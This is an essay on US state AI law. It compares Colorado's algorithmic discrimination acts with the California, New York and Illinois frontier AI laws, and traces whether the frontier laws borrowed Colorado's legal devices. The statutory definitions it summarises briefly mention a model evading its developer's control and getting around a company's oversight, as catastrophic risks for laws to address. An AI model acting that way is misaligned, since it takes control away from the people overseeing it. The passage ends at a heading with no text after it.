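# Legal devices from state algorithmic discrimination laws in state frontier AI laws

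## Two kinds of state AI law and what happened to them

The AI laws that several US states have passed since 2024 fall into two groups. The first group regulates the use of AI in decisions about people, such as whether to hire an applicant or approve a loan, mainly to prevent discrimination. Colorado passed the best-known law of this kind in 2024 and replaced it with a narrower one in 2026. The second group regulates the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, to prevent catastrophes such as an attack with a biological weapon. California, New York and Illinois each have such a law.

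People who draft statutes usually reuse legal devices, which are pieces of statutory design that can move from one law to another, such as a set time in which a company may fix a violation before the state sues. Colorado's 2024 law contained many of these devices and came sixteen months before the first frontier law. Some devices in the frontier laws closely resemble Colorado's. Whether they can have the same effect there depends first on the harm that legislators had in mind.

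### Many small harms and one very large one

Suppose an online lender buys a tool from a software company that scores loan applicants by how likely they are to repay, using postal code as one input. Neither company intends to disadvantage anyone, but applicants from one ethnic group get lower scores than other applicants with the same repayment record, and the lender rejects more of them. Colorado's 2024 law called this algorithmic discrimination. The definition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covers any condition in which the use of an AI system "results in an unlawful ..." that disfavors people because of a protected trait. Because the definition depends on the result, it covers the case even though the lender meant no harm.

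Each of these harms is modest, such as losing a loan or paying more for one. The person harmed can be identified, and the lender can explain the decision to her, correct her application file and reconsider. She cannot tell from her own rejection whether the tool treats her group worse, but anyone with ten thousand files can find out by comparing groups. This evidence builds up as the tool runs, so early cases can help prevent later ones.

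A person with some laboratory training who wants to release a pathogen in a crowded place might get from a frontier model the steps he could not have worked out alone. There may be no early cases to learn from. The first attack could kill hundreds of people whom nobody could have identified in advance, and no appeal or corrected file would help them. The attacker would also be a criminal whom the developer has never met. A law against this kind of harm has to address the risk before the harm occurs, and the company that built the model has much of the knowledge about that risk.

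Colorado's approach covers systems based on their use, so a simple statistical score counts if it influences a loan decision, however little computing went into it. The frontier laws instead cover models and their developers, whatever customers later do with the models. If a lender built its scoring tool on top of a frontier model, both kinds of law would bear on the same software, but the frontier law would not cover bias in the loan scores.

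### What the frontier laws cover

California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions. California's came first, in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text.

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A foundation model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations in its first run and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore qualifies, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The lender's scoring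 tool would not qualify at any scale, because it does only one job.

Anyone who trains or begins to train a frontier model is a frontier developer and has some duties. Heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose annual gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A developer's status can therefore change every January. Affiliates are companies linked to the developer by control, such as a parent or sister company. A small laboratory inside a high-revenue conglomerate thus counts as large, while an independent start-up with $400 million in revenue does not, even if it has trained the most capable model in the world.

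Revenue measures what a company can afford and is at best a rough guide to how dangerous its models are. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53's findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may call for more legislation. The law also directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

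Catastrophic risk is the term that ties the three laws together. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to harm above a set size. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

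- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or in the same way does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The remaining exclusion is for harm from a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

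The would-be attacker's case fits the first item on the list if the risk extends to more than 50 people and the model gives him more help than he could have found in print. The exclusion applies if the model only repeats a published manual. It does not apply merely because a rival company's chatbot would have given the same answer, since that chatbot also runs on a foundation model. An attack that could foreseeably injure only forty people falls below the threshold, even if it is deliberate.

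Discrimination in lending does not count as a catastrophic risk, however many applicants it affects. Suppose the lender's tool wrongly denies 100,000 creditworthy applicants loans worth well over $1 billion. The harm comes from 100,000 separate decisions rather than a single incident, and refusing a loan is not weapons help, an unsupervised crime or a loss of control.

American states put discrimination and catastrophe in separate statutes, with separate definitions and often separate agencies, though they did not have to. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, found that the European Union's rules for the most powerful models cover a wider set of harms, including violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental damage.

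### Colorado's two acts and their relatives

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, the Colorado 2024 Act, on May 17, 2024. The House had passed it nine days earlier by 41 votes to 22. The National Law Review's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* (2024) reported that Polis told legislators he was signing with reservations and urged them to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect.

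*Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, gives February 1, 2026 as the start date for the duties. The central duty required both developers, who build or substantially modify an AI system, and deployers, who use one, to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. In a special session in August 2025, the legislature postponed the start to June 30, 2026.

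Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, 2026, and Polis signed it on May 14, less than seven weeks before the older duties would have begun. It passed 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, far less divided votes than those on the old act. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the old act, was a prime sponsor of the new one.

Official records list May 17, 2024 as the effective date of the first act. The statute became law that day, but its duties were set to take effect later, and no company ever had to comply with them.

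The replacement, the Colorado 2026 Act, applies from January 1, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as a move from a comprehensive governance framework to a regime based on disclosure. The Act drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk programs and impact assessments.

The change is considerable for the rejected loan applicant. Under the 2024 Act, the lender and the software company would each have owed her reasonable care to prevent the discrimination, though the act treated a bank as compliant if its regulator already examined it under suitable rules for such systems. Under the 2026 Act, summarized in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the lender must give her notice of the tool when she applies and, if it refuses her, explain the tool's role within 30 days. She can ask the lender to correct wrong personal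 data and to have a person reconsider the decision. If she believes the tool discriminated against her, she has to rely on older anti-discrimination law, which the 2026 Act leaves in place. Morrison Foerster points out that compliance with the new act is no defense to such a claim.

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, which closely resembled the Colorado 2024 Act and put duties on both developers and deployers, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. Texas enacted HB 149 in June 2025, and it has been in force since January 1, 2026. It resembles the Colorado act less, because its ban on discriminatory AI requires intent. The lender in the example did not intend to discriminate, so it would fall outside the Texas ban but within Colorado's 2024 definition.

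### The three frontier laws

Frontier legislation also began with a failed bill. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. On September 29, 2025, he signed its less strict successor, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. A March 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the 2025 article and replaces it with one whose language is much closer to California's. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

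Illinois came third. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, the date of Dougherty's photograph of the signing in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as July 7.

Law firms have also described the Illinois timetable differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists almost every duty in the act in a passage that opens with January 1, 2028, as if all of them started then. Wilson Sonsini (2026) says most of the provisions take effect on January 1, 2027.

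The statute supports the second reading. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the 2028 date to only two duties. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how it manages catastrophic risk, and must undergo an annual independent audit. The audit duty starts on the 2028 date or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The date for another duty, filing a statement of ownership and contacts with the state, is January 1, 2027.

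The other main duties that the Illinois Act places on developers have no starting date of their own:

- transparency reports on new models;
- reports of critical safety incidents;
- regular summaries of risks from internal use;
- the ban on misleading statements;
- protection for whistleblowers.

The act also has no general effective-date clause. Under Illinois's default rule, a bill passed before June 1 takes effect on the following January 1 unless it names another date. Davis Wright Tremaine and Latham & Watkins both give January 1, 2027 as the effective date for the whole law. The duties without their own dates therefore begin in 2027.

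During 2027, Illinois will require a large developer's transparency report to summarize the risk assessments made under its frontier AI framework, even though the state will not require the framework itself until 2028. This gap should cause little trouble in practice, since California uses the same thresholds and has required the framework since January 2026.

| Law | Signed | Duties begin | Status in early December 2026 |
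|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado 2024 Act (SB 24-205) | May 17, 2024 | First February 1, 2026, then June 30, 2026 | Repealed May 14, 2026; duties never began |
| Colorado 2026 Act (SB 26-189) | May 14, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Enacted, duties pending |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Never | None | Vetoed March 2025 |
| Texas HB 149 | June 2025 | January 1, 2026 | In force |
| California SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | In force |
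| New York RAISE Act | December 2025; amended March 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Enacted, duties pending |
| Illinois Act (SB 315) | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 | Enacted, duties pending |

Both groups of laws have moved toward lighter requirements. CSIS concluded that the heaviest state proposals on frontier AI failed while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law, and Colorado retreated from requiring reasonable care to requiring disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is stronger for frontier models than for loan scores, which lenders used long before the current wave of AI, but Colorado still ended up with a disclosure law.

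Congress has not overridden any of these laws. Two attempts failed in 2025, one of them when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the provision from a budget bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would displace state laws for three years.

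## Whether the frontier laws borrowed from Colorado

A legal device can appear in both the Colorado 2024 Act and a frontier law for one of three reasons. The frontier law's drafters may have copied it from Colorado. Both sets of drafters may have taken it from an older text, such as a state privacy law. Or they may have faced the same practical problem and independently reached the same solution. For example, a legislature that does not want to pay for a new agency will probably leave enforcement to the attorney general, regardless of what Colorado did.

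Colorado's legislators repealed most of the devices in their law before any company had to comply with them. If California took a device from Colorado, along with Colorado's reasons for it, the repeal is a reason to doubt that device in California too. The repeal is a much weaker reason for doubt if California's drafters got the idea from aviation safety or from the AI companies' own practice.

### Three tests of descent

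Shared wording, shared authors and the sources that lawmakers themselves name all help to tell these explanations apart.

Shared wording is the most reliable evidence of borrowing, provided it is unusual. Courts have used the phrase "reasonable care" since the nineteenth century, so two statutes that contain it need not be related. An odd phrase, an arbitrary number or a repeated mistake is better evidence, because two drafters are unlikely to come up with it independently. Even then, a match shows only that the texts are related. Showing which came first, and whether both derive from an older one, requires dates or a third text.

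A shared author shows that someone who worked on the frontier law knew Colorado's devices, but not that this person used them there.

Legislators also name their sources in bill findings, press releases and interviews. This evidence is direct but selective, because a sponsor gains more by crediting a panel of well-known scientists than by crediting a law that another state is postponing, as Colorado was in August 2025. Silence about Colorado is therefore weak evidence by itself that a sponsor did not borrow from its law.

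### California followed its own expert report

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, but its main duties were added later. His press release of July 9, 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, announced amendments that would make the largest developers publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents. The bill already had whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. Wiener attributed the new duties to the recommendations of a working group that Governor Newsom had convened and to the leading developers' voluntary commitments. The findings in the enacted statute, in AGORA's copy, also credit the working group and the developers' voluntary frameworks, and they don't mention Colorado.

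Newsom had asked for the working group's advice in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley led it. It released a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and published the final version on June 17, three weeks before Wiener's amendments. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, take no position on any bill. They set out eight principles in the spirit of "trust but verify", and their more specific advice runs as follows:

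- Developers should disclose more about their training data, safety practices, security, testing before release, and the effects of their models in use. On an index of developers' openness, the average score was 31% for risk mitigation and 15% for downstream impact.
- Outside researchers should be able to test models for risks without fear that the company will ban or sue them.
- Whistleblower protection may need to cover dangerous conduct that breaks a company's own safety policy but no law.
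- Developers should have to report adverse events, and users should be free to. The list of reportable events should start narrow and grow with experience.
- The thresholds that decide which companies a law covers should match its purpose and be easy to revise.

The precedents come from outside AI. The internet's early designers built for a small, trusted community and left security for later. In 1988 the Morris worm, a graduate student's runaway program, compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day, and the underlying weaknesses persisted as the network became commercial. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled future warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco and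 energy cases that companies must disclose what they know about their products and that outsiders must be able to check it. They add three cases that went better (pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts), and for incident reporting they draw on aviation, vaccines and cybersecurity.

The report mentions Colorado's act in only one sentence, in a survey of state laws. That sentence wrongly describes a duty of care to prevent "algorithmic decision-making", when the duty was to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A group that had used the act as a model would probably have caught the error.

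The wording also suggests that SB 53 drew on the report by Bommasani and colleagues. Several of the bill's findings repeat the report's principles almost exactly. Both texts urge policymakers to "simultaneously protect consumers, leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices." The report names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as the key instruments of transparency. The matching finding in SB 53 keeps the sentence but omits third-party evaluations, which the statute does not require. Large frontier developers only have to describe how they use third parties and summarize the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The drafters evidently worked from the report's sentence and removed third-party evaluations because the bill would not require them.

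The borrowing extends to the operative text. When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider how early developers can know whether the law covers them, how complicated it is to find out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Bommasani and colleagues recommend the same three considerations for setting thresholds, which they call determination time, measurability and external verifiability.

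California's legislators did not follow all of the advice. Bommasani and colleagues warn against thresholds based on generic features of a company, because a small firm, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build an influential model. SB 53 still uses revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties. However, the report accepts a revenue threshold where the aim is to shield start-ups, and SB 53's findings state an aim of that kind.

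Shared numbers and terms do not always show borrowing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the figure of 10^26 operations before any of the three states enacted it, so its appearance in a state's law does not prove that the state borrowed from another. The term "safe harbor" can also mislead. In debates about Colorado-style laws, it means protection for companies. Bommasani and colleagues want a safe harbor for outside researchers who probe models for flaws, and they specify in a footnote that they do not mean one for developers.

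SB 53 thus derives from the working group's report and the developers' own frameworks. Where it shares a device with the Colorado 2024 Act, such as requiring developers to report harm to the state, the drafters more likely drew on an older common source or arrived at the device independently than borrowed it from Colorado. They almost certainly knew of the Colorado act, since the report cites it, but nothing in SB 53's text suggests that they worked from it.

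### New York copied California

The wording of New York's amended RAISE Act is close to conclusive evidence that it borrowed from California's law. The New York State Senate's text of the act uses California's wording to define "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "frontier model". It also lists, in the same order as California's law, the ten topics that a frontier AI framework must cover. The New York legislature's findings repeat, with a few words changed, California's statement that developers' voluntary frameworks are good practice but too inconsistent.

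New York's law also appears to contain a copying error. Both New York and California require large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and both exempt those summaries from public records law. California puts the duty in its transparency section, and its exemption refers to that section. New York's drafters put the duty in their reporting section, but their exemption still refers to the transparency section. They probably rearranged California's text and forgot to update the reference.

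The changes that New York's drafters made on purpose mostly tighten California's rules:

- A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. The shorter limit survives from the 2025 text.
- A frontier AI framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic.
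- A developer that wants to send its summaries of internal risk less often than every three months needs the state's agreement. In California it only has to notify the state of another reasonable schedule.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law. Large frontier developers must file ownership and contact details with it and share its costs.

None of these changes came from the Colorado 2024 Act. New York drew directly on California, and through California on the working group and the developers' frameworks. The frontier states may also have influenced each other. Before Wiener expanded SB 53, Bommasani and colleagues had cited frontier bills pending in New York and Illinois as examples of the transparency approach.

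### The sponsor who carried both kinds of bill

New York differs on authorship, because Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, also introduced a Colorado-style bill, A768. In a March 2025 interview, City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York’s AI regulations*, Bores said the consumer bill was "based on a bill that passed in Colorado last year." He described the RAISE Act separately, as a bill about long-term risks from the most advanced AI. The interviewer said that a vetoed California bill had inspired the RAISE Act, and Bores did not dispute this.

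The New York State Assembly's *New York artificial intelligence consumer protection act* (2025), the text of A768, contains nearly all of Colorado's devices. Developers and deployers must use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, and a company that meets the bill's conditions gets a rebuttable presumption that it did so. Deployers must run a risk-management program, judged partly against the NIST AI RMF. Only the attorney general can enforce the bill, and in the first year the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix any curable violation. A company has an affirmative defense if it finds a violation through adversarial testing, cures it in time, and otherwise follows a recognized risk framework.

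Although Bores therefore knew these devices well, the amended RAISE Act's section on violations has no presumption of reasonable care, no cure period and no NIST-based defense. Like A768, it relies on the attorney general for enforcement and creates no private right of action. That similarity need not come from Colorado, because California's law also leaves penalties to the attorney general.

Bores's two bills share one idea, the independent audit. A768 makes an independent bias audit a condition of the presumption. Bores told City & State that the RAISE Act would require a third party to audit each developer's safety plan, but the amended act contains no audit duty. Colorado's bill did not require independent audits. New York City already required bias audits of hiring tools, which is a closer precedent for the audit in A768.

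Sponsoring a bill also doesn't mean a legislator has a settled view of its devices. *Alex Bores Authored & Sponsored Legislation*, a page on the bill tracker LegiPlex, lists Bores as a co-sponsor of A8884, a second bill against algorithmic discrimination that, unlike A768, would let individuals sue. A768 has not advanced. *Enacts the "New York artificial intelligence consumer protection act"*, a page on the tracker PolicyRisk, shows that the Assembly sent it to the same committee in January 2025 and January 2026, with no recorded votes.

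State legislators also meet through the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, which Connecticut senator James Maroney has led. Shared membership would make it easy for drafters to compare bills, but bills are public anyway, so it would be weak evidence of borrowing unless a particular clause appears in both texts.

### The section on general-purpose models that Colorado dropped

Colorado's legislators considered regulating general-purpose models more than a year before California did so. Senator Robert Rodriguez's original bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*, had a separate section on them. It would have applied from January 1, 2026, which by coincidence is the day SB 53 took effect. A developer of a general-purpose model would have had to:

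- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested and how it performed in evaluation;
- give companies that wanted to build on the model enough information to understand its limits and meet their own duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a detailed summary of the content used in training.

The enacted act has no such section and does not define general-purpose models.

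The section came from Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which imposes the same four duties in the same order. The European Parliament had approved the Act a month before Rodriguez introduced the bill. Colorado also used the European definition of a general-purpose model, one that "displays significant generality", and the European list of what the documentation must contain. That list includes an awkward item on what the model is "designed to optimize for and the relevance of the different parameters", which two drafters would not have written independently. Colorado exempted open-source developers from all four duties, while the European exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the training summary and does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

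A768 contains much of the same section but omits the copyright policy and the training summary. Bores traced A768 to the bill that passed in Colorado, but that version no longer contained the section. The drafters must have worked from Colorado's introduced text or from a related bill in another state, so the origins of these bills are more complicated than Bores's one-line account suggests.

The dropped section is also the part of Colorado's bill most similar to SB 53. It contains counterparts to four of the seven basic items in California's transparency report.

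| Item in SB 53's transparency report | Counterpart in Colorado's introduced bill |
|---|---|
| Release date | Date of release |
| Types of output, such as text or images | Type and format of inputs and outputs |
| Intended uses | Tasks the model is intended to perform |
| General restrictions on use | Acceptable use policies |
| Supported languages | None |
| Developer's website | None |
| A way for people to contact the developer | None |

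The two laws overlap, but that does not show that California borrowed from Colorado. SB 53 regulates "foundation models", a term that Bommasani and colleagues also use, and defines them in different words from Colorado's. Colorado's documentation would have gone to companies building on the model, and to the attorney general on request, while California's report goes on a public website. A common source, the model card, better explains the shared items. AI developers already published these short documents, which describe a model and its proper uses. SB 53 accepts a model card as a way to comply, and Colorado's bill, as introduced, mentioned model cards as a form of documentation for high-risk systems.

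If the section had survived, Colorado would have had a transparency law for general-purpose models, but not a frontier law. The section set no threshold for computing power or revenue, and it did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. One stated purpose of the documentation was to help deployers comply with the rest of the bill, which was mainly about discrimination.

### Four criteria for judging a transfer

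Because few of the similarities come from copying, "transfer" has to cover any device that appears in both groups of laws, whether or not it was copied. Four criteria help in judging how well a device has transferred.

A device counts as borrowed only if an enacted frontier law contains it. Vetoed bills and repealed text do not count. The three states can differ, so Illinois may have borrowed a device that California did not.

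To count as borrowed, a legal device must also have kept its function. A safe harbor for outside researchers, for example, shares a name with a safe harbor for companies but serves a different purpose. Conversely, a frontier law can achieve the same effect as an earlier device under a new name.

To enforce a legal duty, someone must be able to detect violations and penalize them. New York requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report, but the main penalty clause in its frontier AI act covers only large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that publishes no report breaks the law but doesn't risk that penalty.

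Finally, the device must suit catastrophic risk. This criterion takes more judgment to apply than the other three, which depend mostly on reading the statutes. A suitable device does some good before the first disaster, even when the person who causes the harm has no connection to the developer. A right to appeal an automated decision could meet the other three criteria but fail this one, because it helps only after the harm is done.

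## Dividing duties between developers and deployers

In the loan example, the lender and the software company each control part of what can go wrong. The software company chose the training data and knows how it tested the tool. The lender sets the cut-off score and decides whether a loan officer checks the result. Colorado's legislators gave each company duties that fit its role. The frontier laws instead put their duties on the company that builds the model.

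### How Colorado split the work

The Colorado General Assembly's 2024 text defines a developer as a person doing business in the state who develops an AI system or "intentionally and substantially modifies" one. A deployer is a person doing business in the state who uses a high-risk AI system. A system is high-risk if, when used, it makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. A decision is consequential if it significantly affects whether or on what terms a person gets education, work, credit, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

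The developer's main job was to document the system and pass the information on. It had to give deployers:

- a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses;
- a summary of the training data and of how the developer had checked it for bias;
- the results of testing and the known limitations, including risks of discrimination;
- instructions for using and monitoring the system;
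- anything else the deployer needed for its own assessment.

The deployer had to assess and control how the system was used. It had to run a risk-management program and complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. It also had to tell people about the system before making a decision about them, and give anyone it turned down an explanation and a chance to appeal.

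Deployers could also pass information back to developers. If one lender sent the software company a credible report that the tool had discriminated, the company had 90 days to warn the attorney general and every other deployer it knew of. A second lender, with only a few hundred files of its own, could then learn of a fault it had too little data to detect.

One company could hold both roles. A lender that built its own scoring tool would have been both a developer and a deployer, though it did not have to write documentation for itself. A lender that bought a tool and changed it also became a developer if the change created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination.

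Dividing duties this way suits discrimination laws because the same tool can be fair when one company uses it and unfair when another does. Suppose the loan tool passes 80% of applicants from one ethnic group and 76% from another with a cut-off of 600, but 40% and 25% with a cut-off of 700. Raising the cut-off lowers the second group's pass rate from 95% of the first group's to about 63%. The software company sold the same software in both cases, and only the lender knows which cut-off it chose.

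The Colorado General Assembly broadened its definition of a high-risk system while working on the bill. In the introduced version, a system was high-risk only if someone had specifically developed and marketed it, or modified it, for consequential decisions. The signed act dropped that condition and defined high-risk systems by what they did in use. A general chatbot that a lender used to judge loan files would therefore have been high-risk under the signed act but not under the introduced version.

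The 2026 Act keeps both roles but narrows the developer's. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a developer owes documentation only if it marketed, configured, sold or otherwise offered its product for use in consequential decisions. A company that makes a component is not a developer if someone builds the component into a decision tool without the company's actual knowledge. A company that builds a tool only for internal use is not a developer either, although it still has a deployer's duties.

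### Where the split came from

Privacy law had a similar pair of roles. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation separates the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. For example, an employer is a controller of its staff records, and the payroll company it hires is a processor. Colorado's 2021 privacy act uses the same terms.

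A processor follows its customer's instructions, but the maker of an AI tool has usually made the important choices before it meets the customer, so the maker has to instruct the user instead. The EU AI Act, the source of the section on general-purpose models in Colorado's original bill, already had this arrangement. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" uses the system under its own authority. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

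Colorado placed more of the duties on the deployer than the EU does. The EU requires the provider of a high-risk system to run the risk-management process and to show, before sale, that the system conforms to the rules. Colorado required the deployer to run the risk program and complete the impact assessment.

### What "deploy" means in the frontier laws

None of the three frontier laws has a separate category for deployers. They classify developers by computing power and revenue, and they impose no duties on a company merely for using a frontier model. They use the verb "deploy", but with a different meaning. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a company deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other software.

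| Law | Developer | To deploy | Duties on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado 2024 Act | Builds or substantially modifies an AI system | Use a high-risk system | Yes |
| Colorado 2026 Act | Builds or sells a decision tool, makes a component meant for one, or turns another product into one | Not defined | Yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Trains, or starts to train, a frontier model with enough computing power of its own | Make a frontier model available to a third party | No |
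| Illinois Act | Nearly the same, in looser words | The same | No |

When a hospital starts using a chatbot to decide which patients to admit, the hospital deploys it under Colorado's 2024 law. Under California's law, the AI company deployed the model when it started selling it, perhaps months earlier. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, also counts as deployment in California, because anyone can then copy and modify the model.

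California's definition of deployment suits a law about release decisions. Deploying a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, triggers the transparency report. Giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so a laboratory can send a model to outside testers before publishing anything. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, a version from before final passage, extends this exception to research.

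New York's penalty for operating a frontier model without a disclosure statement very probably does not apply to users. The New York State Senate's text forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed the statement. The penalty clause refers to "any person" who does these things without a filing, which could seem to include a bank that runs a frontier model on its own servers, since the bank operates the model in the ordinary sense of the word. But the penalty depends on a filing "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers.

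### Models that never leave the laboratory

A definition of deployment that depends on third parties excludes a company's use of its own model. A laboratory could use its most capable model for a year to write code and run experiments without deploying it, and would owe no transparency report. By contrast, under Colorado's 2024 definitions, a company that used its own tool to screen job applicants was a deployer from the first day it did so.

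Developers' internal use of their own models matters more for catastrophic risk than for loan decisions. A developer usually uses its newest model internally before outsiders can test it, and the model may have access to the company's code, computers and unreleased weights. Full automation of AI research by AI would also begin inside the companies, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists that possibility among California's coming problems.

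The frontier laws therefore treat internal use separately. A large frontier developer's framework must cover:

- how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to use a model extensively inside the company;
- how it secures unreleased weights against theft;
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

Catastrophic risk, as the laws define it, can arise from a developer's internal use of a model, even if the model was never on sale. The developer must send the state regular summaries of these risks. In effect, the laws regulate one user of frontier models, the developer itself.

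Most of this protection depends on revenue. A laboratory with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model and keeps it in-house must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, in California, protect whistleblowers. It doesn't need a framework or internal risk summaries. Because it hasn't deployed the model, it also has no transparency report to publish, and almost nobody outside the laboratory would know that the model existed.

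### A small change to a large open model

Firm A trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Firm B downloads them, uses 10^24 operations for fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a model to a purpose), and sells access to the result. Firm A is clearly a frontier developer, but Firm B's status is harder to decide.

B's model is a frontier model, since fine-tuning counts toward the threshold and the total is 3.01 × 10^26 operations. But SB 53 treats someone who trains such a model as a frontier developer only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. B has used 10^24 operations, 1% of the threshold. On the most natural reading, B is not a frontier developer in California or in New York, whose law uses the same words.

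A lawyer could still make a respectable case that SB 53 covers B. To be covered, a person must use as much computing power as would meet the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, and those specifications include the original training run. They also include changes that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model," without requiring that the developer built the earlier model. Courts are to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and a fine-tuned model may be as dangerous as the one it came from.

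The natural reading is still better. If A's computing counted as B's, anyone who had trained a frontier model would meet the condition automatically, and the words "the person has used" would be redundant. The words about intention would still be useful, because they cover a training run that has not finished. SB 53 also directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition aimed at developers "who are themselves at the frontier". B may have no way to find out how much computing A used, since the transparency report need not include that figure. On the broad reading, a hobbyist who adapts A's model on a home computer would become a frontier developer without knowing it.

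The answer is less certain in Illinois. The engrossed text covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", but omits California's words about what the person has used. It probably doesn't cover B either, because the computing power B used in its own training does not meet the specifications, but a court would have less text to rely on.

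The natural reading awkwardly leaves nobody with duties for some frontier models when two companies share the work. Suppose the first trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, which makes the finished model a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer.

Other drafters dealt with fine-tuning expressly. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. B used a three-hundredth, so it would fall outside both rules. Such a rule would make the three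 frontier laws clearer, even if it didn't change B's status.

### An agent without its safeguards

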